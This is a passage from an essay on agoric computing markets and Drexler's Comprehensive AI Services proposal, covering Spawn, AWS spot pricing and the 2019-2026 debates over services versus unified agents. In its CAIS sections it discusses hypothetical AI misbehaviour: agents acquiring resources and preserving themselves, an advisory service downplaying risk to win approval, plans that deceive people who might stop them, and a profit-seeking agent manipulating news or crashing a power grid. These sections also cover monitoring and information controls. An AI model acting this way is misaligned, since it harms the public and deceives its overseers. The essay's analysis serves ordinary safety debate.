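The most direct test of agoric computing's market proposals came from the Xerox Palo Alto Research Center, where Miller was working in 1988. Waldspurger, Hogg and colleagues (1992) built *Spawn*, which auctioned idle time on networked workstations. They described Miller and Drexler's account of computational markets as the most detailed available and noted that hardly anyone had tested the idea.

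Each idle workstation sold its next slice of time, typically 60 seconds, in a sealed-bid auction. The highest bidder got exclusive use of the machine and paid the second-highest bid, or nothing if no one else bid. A running task could keep its machine by paying the going price.

Large programs split into trees of subtasks. A manager at each branch divided incoming money among the subtasks below it but could not create more money. The program spread to more machines when prices fell and shrank when they rose. Managers could mark related tasks as friendly to keep them from bidding up one another's prices.

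Waldspurger and colleagues tested Spawn mainly with Monte Carlo simulations, which repeat a random trial many times and average the results.

| Test | Expected | Observed |
|---|---|---|
| Work done on up to nine machines, compared with running without Spawn | 100% | About 90% |
| Processor time for three tasks, 64 simulated machines | 3 : 2 : 1 | 2.95 : 1.77 : 1 |
| Processor time for three tasks, 36 simulated machines | 10 : 5 : 1 | 12.11 : 4.68 : 1 |
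| Average price per second on six machines | $0.0100 | $0.0098 |
| Price of a faster machine relative to a slower one | 1.4 | About 1.7 |
| Share of machines won by a new, well-funded task | 70% | About 60% |

These are good results for a prototype. Simple programs produced recognizable prices on only a handful of machines, and money worked as a form of priority. The 10% overhead came mostly from detailed logging and a shared file server, and it fell to 7.6% with two-minute time slices.

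Spawn did less well in larger networks, where each machine could communicate only with its neighbors and prices in different places diverged. Waldspurger and colleagues warned that "Spawn is not secure", and they had made no attempt to stop a malicious user from forging currency. The later capability languages had strong security but no market for processor time.

The auctions were another problem. Drexler and Miller had proposed that waiting bids should rise automatically until they win. Waldspurger and colleagues examined a repeated auction of this kind, with three bidders whose funds grew by $3, $2 and $1 per round. The price averaged $6 but swung between $3 and $8. Over a long run the bidders won time in the ratio 3.43 : 2 : 1, and over shorter periods the shares were much less even.

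The average of $6 is the sum of the three funding rates, so a scheduler can divide the processor's time 3:2:1 without an auction. This gives exact shares and a steady price with less overhead, and tasks can still look for cheaper machines. Waldspurger and colleagues recommended this rule for future systems. Their experiment supported budgets and prices but gave evidence against bidding for each slice of time.

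Other researchers kept trying to build such markets. In *Economic Markets as a Means of Open Mobile-Agent Systems*, Bredin, Kotz and Rus (1999) proposed that programs that move between computers should buy resources from their hosts. They discussed related systems, including POPCORN, a market for small pieces of parallel programs, and MarketNet, which relied on payment alone for security. They listed cheap, verifiable currency, good pricing rules and common standards as unfinished work. Metering every instruction would probably add too much overhead, while a flat fee would overcharge or undercharge most programs. Because a traveling program's money is data, a dishonest host might also be able to read it.

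### Amazon's auction for spare machines

Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud-computing business, began auctioning spare capacity in December 2009. According to AWS's *Amazon EC2 Spot Instances*, customers bid the most they would pay per hour for a virtual machine. Amazon then computed a "spot price" for each type of machine, charged every winner that price, and shut down any machine whose user had bid less. *The Price is (Not) Right*, by Irwin, Shenoy and colleagues, called this the first large-scale public use of dynamic market pricing to allocate computing, after decades of research.

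For example, suppose Amazon has three spare machines and receives bids of 10, 8, 6 and 5 cents. The top three bidders get machines and each pay 5 cents, the highest losing bid. If someone else bids 9 cents, the price rises to 6 cents and the customer who bid 6 loses the machine, perhaps halfway through a job.

EC2 spot pricing may not have been much of a market, since Amazon was the only seller and controlled the supply. *Deconstructing Amazon EC2 Spot Instance Pricing* (Agmon Ben-Yehuda, Ben-Yehuda and colleagues, 2013) studied 64 price histories, mostly from the first half of 2010. Within a narrow band of prices, the share of time a machine was available rose almost linearly with the bid, and the pattern was the same across regions with different supply and demand. Independent customers would be unlikely to produce such regularity. The paper concluded that Amazon usually drew the price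 at random from a fixed range and ignored lower bids, probably because it had more spare machines than customers.

Bids seem to have mattered more when machines were scarce. In *Price Spikes Impact Amazon Spot Cloud Market*, the journalist Rich Miller (2011) reported that prices for machines that normally cost less than a dollar an hour had sometimes reached $999. Amazon blamed limited capacity and customers who bid far above the usual price to avoid interruptions. Such bids cost little when few people make them, but when many do and capacity runs short, one of them sets the price for everybody.

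Irwin and colleagues traced the volatility of Amazon's spot price to the company's promise that a machine would run as long as its user's bid exceeded that price. Amazon could take back a machine only by raising the price above the bid, so every sudden shortage had to cause a sudden price increase.

Amazon dropped bidding for EC2 Spot machines on November 28, 2017. Under the new model, prices follow long-term trends in supply and demand (AWS, *Amazon EC2 Spot introduces new pricing model*, 2017). In *New Amazon EC2 Spot pricing model*, Chelupati and Pary told customers that they no longer needed to study past prices to work out a bid, and that higher bidders would no longer displace them. Customers can still set a maximum price, but Amazon can take back a machine even when the price is below that maximum.

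The change hurt some customers. Irwin and colleagues explained that sophisticated users had relied on past prices to predict interruptions, and had bid more to be interrupted less often. These users could also place the same bid for a group of machines to make sure that all of them stopped together, which helps when the parts of a job have to wait for one another. According to Data Center Dynamics' *Amazon's spotty pricing*, the change also raised prices.

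The cloud company Rackspace brought back auctions for spare machines in 2024, according to its *History of Spot Instances*. But the largest seller had switched to slow-moving prices after almost eight years of bidding.

### Why so few programs trade with one another

In *Markets and Computation*, Miller and Drexler suggested several reasons why nobody had yet built an agoric system. Trading added overhead in small systems, and better programming tools had let one person, or a small group who trusted each other, manage ever larger programs. The big research networks were also mostly nonprofit, and academics already earned a reputation by sharing useful software. They expected the need for markets to grow as systems became larger and more open, and as automated programming systems with limited understanding began to write code.

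These explanations were reasonable in 1988 but are less convincing for the decades that followed, when markets inside programs stayed rare even though networks became enormous and commercial.

In 2019 Wei Dai, known for an early digital money proposal called b-money, suggested that markets often give programs the wrong incentives. Dai's example is an object that stores valuable data in a lookup table and answers queries. Keeping only one copy is efficient, but it makes the object a monopolist. If its prices are set to maximize profit, they will be too high.

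A hypothetical example shows the loss. Answering a query costs the table 1 unit. Five callers each have one query, worth 10, 8, 6, 4 and 2 units to them, and the table must charge them all the same price.

| Price | Queries answered | Table's profit | Total gain to table and callers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | 9 | 9 |
| 8 | 2 | 14 | 16 |
| 6 | 3 | 15 | 21 |
| 4 | 4 | 12 | 24 |
| 2 | 5 | 5 | 25 |

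The table makes the most profit at a price of 6. The callers whose queries are worth 4 and 2 don't buy answers, although each answer would cost only 1 to produce, so the system loses 3 + 1 = 4 units of value. Callers may also waste resources to avoid the fee. If one of the remaining callers can keep its own cache for 5 units per query, doing so is cheaper than paying 6, even though the table could do the same work for 1.

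A programmer can fix this by merging the table and its callers into one economic agent. Payments between them then cancel out, and the merged agent answers every query worth more than 1 unit, for a total gain of 25. But it may now be the only seller of something that other programs need. The programmer then has the same reason to merge it with its customers, and so on until little of the market is left.

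The lookup-table agents of 1988 do not solve this problem. They choose among rival kinds of table that do the same job, so competition can keep down the price of a table's design. Dai's example concerns the data in the table, which may have no substitute. Charging each caller a different price could avoid lost sales, but it would require knowing what each query was worth.

One person who replied to Dai objected that monopoly is a problem for markets in general, so it can't explain why software has so few of them. The objection is fair, but merging is unusually easy in software. Companies that merge have to combine staff, contracts and management, while a programmer who controls both objects may only have to delete the code that charges for queries.

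Other replies offered different explanations:

- Software that handles money needs much better security than most existing software has, and Miller's efforts to replace insecure languages and operating systems had had little success.
- Setting up offers, contracts, payments and penalties may cost more than a market saves. Programs also have no preferences beyond those their programmers give them, so there is less scattered knowledge for prices to collect.
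- Most programmers already cooperate with the colleagues whose code they use. Trade between companies might offer more, but the first company to adopt it would gain little.
- Engineers can get much of the benefit by writing a control program that assigns a cost to each resource, with no buying or selling.
- Markets for computing do exist, but at a coarser scale. Cloud companies sell memory and processing by the second, and customers write programs that decide how much to buy.

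The reply about cooperation fits the evidence best. Spawn ran without strong security because its users had little reason to cheat one another, but for the same reason they could agree on how to share the machines. Cloud computing involves separate owners, and customers pay for it. Coase's account of firms would predict roughly this pattern, with prices between organizations and direction inside them. Security explains less, since cloud customers pay through ordinary accounts and contracts. Transaction costs explain why trade stops well above the level of small objects. But Amazon's auction ran at an enormous scale, so it probably ended more because of unpredictable prices and interruptions than because of transaction costs.

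### Consequences for later proposals

The two halves of the 1988 program, capability security and a market for computing, now need separate arguments. A later plan can adopt the first without the second. The success of the escrow contract is little evidence that prices would coordinate a large system well. Nor does Spawn's use of prices show that the system could withstand an attack.

For proposals that divide AI into many services, ownership matters more than the number of parts. If different companies own the services, the companies have a reason to charge one another, and the 1988 argument about prices applies fairly directly. If one company owns them all, it can allocate computing by budget or by rule, and by Dai's argument it has a reason to remove internal prices wherever they discourage useful work. The services might still be separate pieces of software, but a designer would need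 a reason other than trade to keep them apart.

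## Comprehensive AI services in 2019 and its debt to the 1988 papers

In a 2019 technical report, Drexler argued that advanced AI will probably consist of many systems doing separate jobs, and that people will find it easier to control in that form. His reasons come from software engineering and from the way people develop AI, and trade plays almost no part in them.

Drexler proposed comprehensive AI services (CAIS) as an alternative to a scenario that Nick Bostrom had explored in *Superintelligence* (2014). In that scenario, somebody builds a unified agent, a single AI system with broad abilities that pursues its own open-ended goals. The agent improves its own design, each improvement helps it find the next, and it becomes far more capable than its builders. In CAIS, general intelligence is instead a property of many services together, including the service of developing new ones.

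### Services that make services

A service is a task that a system performs for a client, who may be a person or another program. An AI service in this sense delivers a bounded result with bounded resources in a bounded time. Drexler's standard example is translating a sentence. These bounds don't limit the skill involved. A translator might need to know history, chemistry and psychology, and might outdo any human, but its job still ends when the sentence is translated.

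In Drexler's account, CAIS is general because it can create new services on demand, so no single service has to be general. If a client wants something that no existing service provides, development services work out what the client means, then design, train and test a system that does it. Other development services built those development services, in a regress that Drexler calls "loopy, not infinite". Drexler also uses "comprehensive" to mean as much as "general" does in "artificial general intelligence". By definition, then, CAIS can do as much as artificial general intelligence, but this doesn't establish that it is a practical way to build AI.

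The model depends on separating learning from competence. People call a child intelligent for learning quickly and an expert intelligent for what they can already do. The two usually go together in humans, but AI developers routinely separate them by training a system and then deploying fixed copies that do the work without learning from it. A translation service therefore doesn't need to be able to build translation services, and its developers can test a version knowing that it won't change after release.

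AI systems can also pool what they learn. If 100,000 self-driving cars send their data to one development center, an hour of driving by the whole fleet provides more than 11 years' worth of continuous experience, so the fleet can learn much faster than a car that uses only its own trips.

A large collection of services needs a way to send each request to the right one. Drexler suggests representing tasks and services as vectors, or lists of numbers, with similar ones close together. In an invented two-dimensional example, a request sits at (0.6, 0.8), one service at (0.8, 0.6) and another at (1, 0). Multiplying matching coordinates and adding the results gives a similarity of 0.96 for the first service and 0.6 for the second, so the request goes to the first. If no service is close enough, the request passes to services that develop new ones, which can handle a wider range of tasks but take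 longer. The online retailer Alibaba was already using this type of search to recommend products from a catalog of billions.

### Recursive improvement without a self

Drexler did not expect CAIS to develop slowly. The argument for rapid progress is a short deduction:

1. Advances in AI will let people automate and speed up all human tasks, a little at a time.
2. The parts of AI research that people still do are human tasks.
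3. Advances in AI will therefore let people automate and speed up all of AI research.

The first step is an assumption, but believers in superintelligent agents have to make it too. The conclusion is about research as a whole, which includes separate tasks such as inventing training methods, designing networks, building benchmarks and designing chips. None of these tasks needs a system that can do everything. By 2017 researchers were already using AI to search for better network designs, although people still had to define what the search covered. As more of these tasks become automatic, the research cycle gets faster without any one system rewriting itself.

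Drexler also argued that people could supervise this process without slowing it down. Basic research produces algorithms and tools, and it need not act on the outside world. People can set its objectives and monitor its results without approving every step. Applications affect people directly, so they need much closer guidance, but making a useful product already involves finding out what people want. This division is sensible as long as the research systems lack ways to act outside the laboratory.

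### Why many services need not add up to one agent

Some AI safety researchers assumed that any group of highly capable, rational AI systems would behave like a single agent. Part of the background is John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern's theorem that an agent whose choices meet certain consistency conditions acts as if it assigns a number, or utility, to each outcome and always chooses the option with the highest expected utility.

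These conditions are easy to meet, even for a system without grand ambitions. A system that does nothing meets them, and so does one that acts only once, because it makes no second choice that could conflict with the first. A translator can meet them with a utility function that covers only the sentence it is translating.

Bostrom had argued that agents with a wide range of final goals would seek to preserve themselves, become more intelligent and acquire resources, because these help with most goals. In conversation with Drexler around 1990, Minsky gave the example of a machine told to play the best possible game of chess, which might turn everything it could reach into chess-playing machinery. Drexler accepted the argument for goals without limits of scope or time, but a service that must finish in one second gains nothing from resources that arrive next year. Bostrom had also argued that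 almost any level of intelligence can be combined with almost any goal, and Drexler pointed out that this includes small goals.

There is still the question of what the services do together. Drexler's answer is that no standard way exists to combine the utilities of several agents into one. An invented case shows how a group can fail to have a utility function even though each member has one. Three services rank designs A, B and C, and the majority decides between each pair:

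| Service | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | B | C |
| 2 | B | C | A |
| 3 | C | A | B |

A beats B by two votes to one, B beats C, and C beats A. No set of numbers can describe these choices, because A's number would have to be higher than B's, B's higher than C's, and C's higher than A's. A client can also consult one service and then ask its rival, which is impossible with a single agent.

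This is a good reply to anyone who thinks that a group of services must act as one agent. A particular group still might, and Drexler claims only that it "need not". He also concedes that a large collection of services would tend to preserve itself, improve its technology and acquire resources, because people keep and fund the services they find valuable. He thinks the global economy already does all this, and that attributing a "will" to it would be like attributing one to an ecosystem. This is close to the 1988 argument in "The marketplace of mind" that a society can be intelligent without being an individual. Drexler's point is less reassuring than it may sound, because a system can grow in a harmful direction without willing anything.

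### A footbridge, from request to construction

Drexler worked through the example of engineering design because it seems to require the sort of system that people worry about, one that understands the world, makes plans and talks to humans. The invented example below, in which a town wants a footbridge over a river, follows Drexler's structure.

| Stage | What the services do | What the town decides |
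|---|---|---|
| Conversation | Turn wishes, sketches and pictures of other bridges into an informal description, and raise likely concerns such as wheelchair access | Whether the description is right |
| Specification | Translate the description into a span, a load, a flood height and a cost limit | Which requirements to relax if they conflict |
| Design | Generate candidates, simulate them, score them and try again, reusing parts of earlier designs from a shared library | Nothing, unless the search shows that the requirements are impossible |
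| Screening | Compare the best designs and look for risks and ways they could fail | Which design to build, if any |
| Use | Monitor the finished bridge and send the results to the developers of the design services | Whether to repair or change the bridge |

None of these services has the job of getting a bridge built by any means necessary. The design service is finished when it delivers its candidate designs. A unified agent would have to do the same work, and combining it in one system would only make the steps harder to inspect.

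The town still has to trust the advice it gets at the screening stage. Suppose a design is worth 10 units to the town if built, and the town has a 50% chance of accepting it. If developers reward the advisory service for results, the service's expected score is 0.5 × 10 = 5. By playing down the risk of flooding, it could raise the chance of acceptance to 90% and its expected score to 9. Drexler proposed rewarding the service for the value of the result *given that the client accepts*. Its score is then 10 whether or not it plays down the risk, so it gains nothing by manipulating the town.

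This removes one motive for deception, but someone still has to check that the design is worth 10. Competition can also bring the motive back. If developers keep whichever advisory services attract the most customers, they will select for appealing advice over good advice. Drexler acknowledged this and compared it to news stories that spread whether or not they are true.

Human choices also take time. Peter McCluskey, in remarks the economist Robin Hanson quoted in *How Lumpy AI Services?*, guessed that human checks might delay a cure for cancer by hours or months compared with a unified agent. McCluskey had not found a realistic case where the delay would create a strong incentive to use such an agent, but thought this one came unsettlingly close. Drexler notes in his report that law and medical ethics already require people to oversee experiments and treatments, so at least some of the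 delay would exist anyway.

### Controlling what goes in and out

Drexler assumed that neural networks would remain opaque and looked for safety measures that would work anyway. The most basic is to control the information a system receives. A system can use only information that was in its training or inputs, or that it can infer from them. Inference has limits, since nobody could work out the text of a Wikipedia article from knowledge of physics alone.

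These limits still apply when services work together, because a service cannot pass on information it doesn't have, however it encodes its messages. Developers can also control memory by running a fresh copy of a service for each task. This resembles capability security, in which an object cannot hand over access that it never had. However, an intelligent system may well infer a withheld fact, whereas an object cannot derive an unforgeable reference by computation.

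Requests between services can also warn of danger. A system that organizes food production would normally call on services that prepare and deliver food. If it began calling on services that make nerve poisons and put them in food, a monitor could raise an alarm without understanding the messages.

Withholding information does not help when a job needs broad knowledge, as translation does in Drexler's example. For such jobs, Drexler relied more on how developers optimize the system. Engineers who optimize a car for racing end up with one that cannot carry a busload of passengers. Similarly, if computing has a cost, optimizing a translator should remove any ability that does not help it translate, including the ability to make elaborate plans. Stronger optimization then makes the system narrower and safer, not more dangerous as many people had expected.

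The argument is easier to assess with numbers, which are invented here. Developers score each system by its quality minus a weight times the computing it uses:

| System | Quality | Computing used | Score at weight 0.1 | Score at weight 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow translator | 90 | 10 | 89.0 | 89.9 |
| Translator that can also plan | 91 | 40 | 87.0 | 90.6 |

The developers keep the narrow translator at the higher weight and the broader one at the lower weight. Drexler's argument holds only when the drawbacks of extra abilities outweigh their benefits. Critics of CAIS doubt that this will usually be the case, because general systems may do many jobs better than specialized ones.

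Drexler noted that developers can choose the weight to shape the system and don't have to match it to the real cost of computing. But a developer who sets it high for safety may lose customers to a rival who accepts a broader system to get slightly better translations.

Developers can add a penalty for side effects that people would care about. To estimate this penalty, Drexler proposed training a separate service to predict human approval and disapproval from news, fiction, law, philosophy and other records of how people react to events. The service could flag a harmful plan only if some part of the system had predicted the harm.

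The remaining safeguard is competition between independently developed systems, as in Drexler's approach to getting trustworthy answers. Engineers already compare rival proposals, ask for independent reviews and have one team attack what another has built, and Drexler expected these methods to work with superhuman systems too. This is a reasonable extension of ordinary practice, but someone has to fund systems that really differ from one another.

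### The risks Drexler conceded

Drexler did not claim that CAIS would be safe by default. Its services could include building a dangerous unified agent, and he thought people probably would build such agents unless something actively prevented it. Criminals and hostile governments could use the same services as everyone else. Even without malice, a service that is useful to one person can threaten another's job, privacy or security.

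Some services would harm people who welcomed them. Drexler mentioned XiaoIce, a chatbot whose developers trained it to form supportive emotional relationships with people and to make conversations last as long as possible. Better AI would do both more effectively, and Drexler thought the resulting questions about values and policy might be intractable.

Services might also interact in ways that make the whole group behave like an agent, even if nobody planned it. Drexler saw no sharp line between safe services and unsafe agents, and called for more research on where the danger begins.

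Drexler singled out an adaptive agent with an open-ended goal, such as making money, as an especially difficult case. Elsewhere in the report, he imagined a learning system with full access to the internet and a reward for every dollar that reaches certain accounts. It could bet against a company's shares and then manipulate the news or crash a power grid. Miller and Drexler had welcomed programs that own their earnings and copy themselves, relying on encapsulation to restrain them, but a power grid has no such protection against a program that has found a way into its controls.

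Drexler's main remedy was to use powerful services to prepare before dangerous agents arrive. Services would simulate attacks and defenses. Governments or others would then deploy surveillance of physical threats and security systems with far more resources than any likely attacker. This assumes that the services come first and that their owners can agree on who runs the security systems. Drexler admitted that the proposal raised more questions than it answered.

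CAIS also doesn't specify who owns the services, so thousands of them could still belong to one owner. Drexler thought automated research could remain spread across many organizations, but that a leader with rapidly improving private tools might pull far ahead of the rest.

### How much came from the 1988 papers

Drexler does not mention agoric computing when he explains in the preface what prompted the report. He describes a growing gap between theories that equated advanced AI with powerful agents and the actual development of AI as an expanding set of services. The reference list does not include the 1988 papers, Hayek or Coase. The report mentions markets only in passing, once alongside battlefields as a place where fast reactions are valuable and once in a remark about gaining market share, and it gives prices only for computer hardware.

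The missing references are weak evidence against influence, because Drexler says in the preface that he made "little effort" to give full credit for ideas. He adds that ideas which seem natural or familiar very likely have antecedents the report does not cite. These could easily include his own work from thirty years earlier.

The 2019 report documents personal connections. In the acknowledgements, Drexler thanks Miller and Eric Tribble, apparently the programmer who worked with Miller on the language Joule. In the afterword, he borrows a phrase from Chip Morningstar, Miller's co-author on the 2000 paper about smart contracts, for ideas that are obvious once somebody points them out. But the acknowledgements list dozens of people, many of them AI safety researchers, without specifying what any of these three contributed to the model.

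Soon after the report came out, Hanson wrote in *How Lumpy AI Services?* that Drexler's vision "seems built on" agoric computing, but offered no evidence beyond the resemblance. Later commentators who had talked with Drexler believed that thinking about economies helped produce CAIS, and they cited *Markets and Computation*. They said they were not claiming that it was the main source, and pointed to other roots in engineering and physics.

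Drexler's work on nanotechnology is another possible source. McCluskey, again as Hanson quotes him, observed that CAIS takes the "self" out of self-improvement much as Drexler's later designs for tiny factories took it out of self-replication. In both cases Drexler replaced a machine that does everything with a more ordinary process of production. Much of the rest could have come from software engineering, where encapsulation and specialized modules were standard practice by 2019.

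Drexler co-wrote the 1988 agoric papers, so they very likely had some influence on CAIS, but nobody has documented which parts came from them. The best candidate is the idea of a highly intelligent system with no single mind or goal. It appears in both the papers and CAIS, and it is much less common in software engineering than modules are.

### What Drexler kept, dropped and added

| Feature | Miller and Drexler, 1988 | Drexler, 2019 |
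|---|---|---|
| Basic unit | An object of any size | A service with a bounded task |
| Separation of parts | Encapsulation of information, access and resources, enforced against hostile code | Modular design, with limits on information, memory and computing that developers choose |
| Specialization | Objects sell what they do well | Separate skills are easier to learn, test and reuse |
| Intelligence of the whole | A market that achieves many people's goals | A pool of services that can create new ones |
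| Sharing out computing | Owners sell it at market prices | Developers and managers allocate it |
| Choosing a supplier | Price, reputation and business agents | Similarity between task and service |
| Reason to do good work | Payment and repeat business | Training, testing and selection by developers |
| Improvement | Programs that earn money survive and spread | Automated research, guided by people |

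Encapsulation was a strict rule in the 1988 papers but is weaker in CAIS, where boundaries mostly give developers opportunities for control that they may or may not use. Drexler wrote of similar distinctions in machine learning that "having affordances for control in itself precludes neither accidents nor abuse." The report cites seL4, an operating system with mathematically proven security properties, as evidence that strong protection is possible. But it uses "capabilities" to mean abilities, and it does not require services to act only through unforgeable references.

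The largest omission from CAIS is the market, including currency, property rights and auctions. The weight on computing in Drexler's scoring rule works a little like a price, since it leads developers to give up abilities that are not worth the computing they use. But a developer can set this weight without knowing anything about other users, whereas a market price reflects what those users would do with the same resources.

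Matching tasks to services by similarity does not fill the gap. The theorem prover and the fluid-flow simulation from 1988 would both match the faster machine best, and similarity does not show which would lose more by moving. In CAIS, somebody has to know this and act on it. Drexler mentions human judgments about competing projects and management services that direct resources to productive research. He does not explain how the managers would get the scattered knowledge that Hayek thought no central board could collect.

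This may be a smaller problem inside one company than across a whole economy, and companies that own different services could charge each other. Nothing in CAIS prevents that, and Hanson read the proposal that way, describing services "often supplied by separate firms". But Drexler's safety measures depend on bounded tasks, controlled information and independent checks, and a developer can adopt all of them without a market. A market would also add the incentive that Drexler worried about in advisory services, where the system that wins the most customers may not serve them best.

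## Whether AI divides into services or merges into general systems, 2019 to 2026

Comprehensive AI services (CAIS) depends on the claim that many systems with bounded jobs can do whatever one broad system could do, with little loss of efficiency. A developer has to decide whether a system should learn a new task or hand it to another system, which is Coase's question about companies applied to AI.

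Four detailed responses to Drexler's report appeared within weeks. Rohin Shah's is dated January 8, 2019, Richard Ngo's January 12, Peter McCluskey's January 30 and Robin Hanson's February 14, according to a reading list on the EA Forum, a discussion site of the effective altruism movement. Shah and Ngo, both AI safety researchers, doubted that separate services could compete with a unified agent. McCluskey was undecided, and Hanson sided with Drexler.

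### Hanson's comparison with firms

In *How Lumpy AI Services?*, Hanson started from Marx and Engels, who expected capitalism to concentrate each industry in one monopolist and then merge the monopolists into a few giants. Economists who study the "make or buy" decision have since worked out why most firms stay smaller. A firm does better to make something itself if that thing must fit closely with the firm's main decisions, or if a useful contract with an outsider is hard to write. Otherwise, smaller firms tend to be more efficient.

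Hanson calls a set of tasks a "lump" if splitting it up would make it much less efficient. Drexler's critics expected AI to form an enormous lump, and Hanson thought they were repeating an old mistake. People have often overestimated how easy it is to build huge companies, or large software systems without much internal structure. Even the best machine learning systems of 2019 had a lot of structure, and Hanson expected systems of wider scope to need more. Hanson advised anyone worried about giant AI companies to remove other things that make technology firms large, such as patent pools, the fixed cost of complying with regulations, and taxes on exchanges between firms but not within them.

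This comparison is useful because it replaces a vague question about the nature of intelligence with one about costs. But firms stop growing partly because managers struggle to direct more and more people. A neural network that learns another task doesn't need another manager, and what it learned from earlier tasks may help with the new one. The main limit on firms could therefore be much weaker in AI.

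### The case for one large system

In a summary with the same title as Drexler's report, Shah (2019) expected services to come first, because structured systems tend to need less computing, but expected a unified agent to outperform them at most tasks once somebody could build one. Shah argued from the recent history of deep learning. End-to-end training, in which a single network learns the whole path from input to output without hand-designed stages, had worked better than structured approaches in computer vision and language processing, and robotics seemed to be going the same way.

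A structured system can lose information when one service passes its output to another. For example, if one service transcribes a speech and a second translates the transcript, the speaker's tone is lost, so the second service can't tell sarcasm from sincerity. A single network trained on both steps can keep whatever information improves the translation.

In *Comments on Comprehensive AI Services*, Ngo (2019) gave the writing of that essay as an example of a task that is hard to divide among services. Ngo had formed an overall impression of Drexler's ideas through reading and conversation, and had to keep it in mind and revise it while writing. It was hard to see how one service could hold this understanding and pass it to another that writes essays. Ngo accepted that advanced AI might have parts, but objected to insisting that people be able to understand what the parts do and how they connect,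 since people don't know the best way to divide up thinking. If any useful piece of computation counts as a service, then so does each lobe of a human brain, and dividing a system into services no longer makes it safer.

Ngo also pointed out that people use largely the same mental abilities for most of their tasks. If many services need the same abilities, a developer can save effort by merging those services. If the merged system can also learn new tasks quickly, it is close to the general agent that Drexler wanted to avoid.

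Even if the services stay separate, an overseer has to combine them for each new task. Ngo worried that this overseer would need broad knowledge, superhuman planning and very long assignments, and that if it were goal-directed, it could use all the other services to pursue its goal. Ngo guessed that Drexler would build the overseer out of bounded services too, which leaves open whether such an overseer could compete.

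Wei Dai raised a related problem in reply to Shah. A planning service might only return a plan for curing cancer, but the plan could still include deceiving anyone who might stop it. Shah answered that the dangerous subgoals would belong to the plan rather than the planner, which ought to make them easier to find and fix, but admitted being unable to say exactly why. This helps somewhat if people read the plans. But Ngo expected companies to remove people wherever they no longer improved on the AI's advice, until the services effectively became one system with a goal such as maximizing shareholder value. According to Ngo, Drexler agreed that this was dangerous and considered it more relevant than other threats.

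McCluskey's doubts were about engineering. Dividing a program into modules normally makes it easier to develop, but this seemed less important in machine learning, where a typical system learns from scratch things it could get from another component. But learned components usually sit inside much larger ordinary programs, where modules are still valuable. McCluskey proposed self-driving cars as a test. The driving software should combine more than ten independently trained modules if Drexler was broadly right, and fewer if he was wrong. A quick search didn't establish which was the case.

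### When one model is cheaper than many

The argument for merging is about economies of scope, the savings from producing different things together rather than separately. In an invented example, a company can train a small model for each task at a cost of 10 units, then pay 1 unit per million uses. Or it can train one general model for 60 units and adapt it to each task for 2 more, but then pay 3 units per million uses.

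| Tasks | Uses per task | Separate small models | One general model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1 million | 5 × (10 + 1) = 55 | 60 + 5 × (2 + 3) = 85 |
| 20 | 1 million | 20 × (10 + 1) = 220 | 60 + 20 × (2 + 3) = 160 |
| 20 | 5 million | 20 × (10 + 5) = 300 | 60 + 20 × (2 + 15) = 400 |

At a million uses per task, the general model is cheaper if there are more than 10 tasks. At 4 million or more uses per task, it is never cheaper, because the extra running cost cancels the saving on training.

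The table assumes that the small models never hand work to one another. If they do, and hand-offs add 1 unit per million uses, the separate models in the last row also cost 400 and lose their advantage. Shah and Ngo in effect expected expensive hand-offs and a lot of shared learning. Drexler expected the cost of computing to push developers toward systems with no more ability than the job requires.

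### What foundation models changed

A month after Drexler's report came out, OpenAI published its first paper on the language model GPT-2. Later language models made it normal to build on foundation models, each trained on very broad data and then adapted to many tasks. LessWrong's index of posts on comprehensive AI services, *AI Services (CAIS)*, lists two reassessments from 2023: Matthew Barnett's "Updating Drexler's CAIS model" (June 16) and Drexler's "'Reframing Superintelligence' + LLMs + 4 years" (July 10).

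Barnett thought the 2019 report had missed foundation models. He had understood it to describe, in general, developers training a new model from scratch for each task with as little computing as possible, so that automation spreads gradually from tasks that need little computing to tasks that need more. This is reasonable when training takes little computing, but extremely wasteful when an adequate model takes about 10²⁵ calculations to train.

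In Barnett's hypothetical example, automating each task separately costs $1 trillion, while a general model costs $999 billion plus $1 billion to adapt it to each task. The two approaches cost the same for one task, but for 100 tasks, separate automation costs $100 trillion and the general model costs about $1.1 trillion. Automation could then arrive all at once, the opposite of what Hanson had predicted.

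An enormous fixed cost also limits the market to a few developers. Barnett thought a company with a hundredth of the leader's training compute would have practically no customers. Most services would be based on the same few models, so a problem in one model could spread through the economy.

Barnett still expected specialization, because general models are expensive to run. A developer can adapt a general model to one task and then compress it. In the invented example above, suppose this costs 5 units per task and cuts the running cost to 1 unit per million uses. The 20 heavily used tasks then cost 60 + 20 × (5 + 5) = 260, less than with either other method. Translation is a good candidate for this, but running a company may need too much breadth for a compressed model to do it well.

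Some of Barnett's criticism applies more to how people read the report than to what Drexler wrote. Drexler had accepted that a translation service could have very broad knowledge. One person who replied to Barnett also remembered Drexler saying that all the services could easily exist on one floor of DeepMind's building. A market with three dominant developers is therefore compatible with CAIS, though not with Hanson's reading of it as services from many separate firms.

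In his own reassessment, Drexler conceded that a single general technology was providing many kinds of services, whereas he had envisioned specialized systems providing specialized services. He wrote that general agents might be easier to build than he had thought, and that language models had significantly weakened his argument that such agents would be more complex than services. He also acknowledged that these models could act out the role of a dangerous agent, whether or not that was rational.

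But Drexler argued that general ability makes specialization easier, since developers can further train or instruct a broad model to do a narrow job. He still knew of "no persuasive argument for the superior value" of powerful unified agents.

People who replied to Drexler gave reasons why some users might prefer a single general system to a set of services. In a military conflict, a system that keeps the whole situation in one place may react faster than several that have to coordinate. A person who simply wants more money may prefer an agent that earns it with almost no supervision, even if services could do all the productive work in the economy. Owen Cotton-Barratt's admiring guide, *How (and why) to read Drexler on AI* (2026), also lists the demand for agents among the questions that Drexler says little about, along with the trend toward very big models that only a few companies can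 afford. The gap on demand is serious, because customers could choose agents even if services were cheaper and safer.

### Drexler's later case for many small models

In June 2025 Drexler made a new cost argument in *Orchestrating Intelligence*, an essay in his newsletter, *AI Prospects*. The computing needed to train a language model is roughly proportional to its number of parameters (the adjustable numbers in the network) times the amount of text it learns from. Developers normally increase both together, so a model ten times as large takes about a hundred times as much computing to train. By this calculation, the computing used to train one model with 500 billion parameters could instead train 100 models with 50 billion each, or 10,000 with 5 billion each. The smaller models would have 10 to 100 times as many parameters in total and do 10 to 100 times as much work per dollar.

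The arithmetic is right, but the comparison makes the small models look better than they are. Each would have to learn grammar, common sense and basic reasoning, so much of their extra capacity would hold duplicate knowledge, which is Ngo's point about shared abilities. Each of the 100 models would also learn from a tenth as much text as the large one, so together they would need ten times as much text, and it would have to be good material on each specialty.

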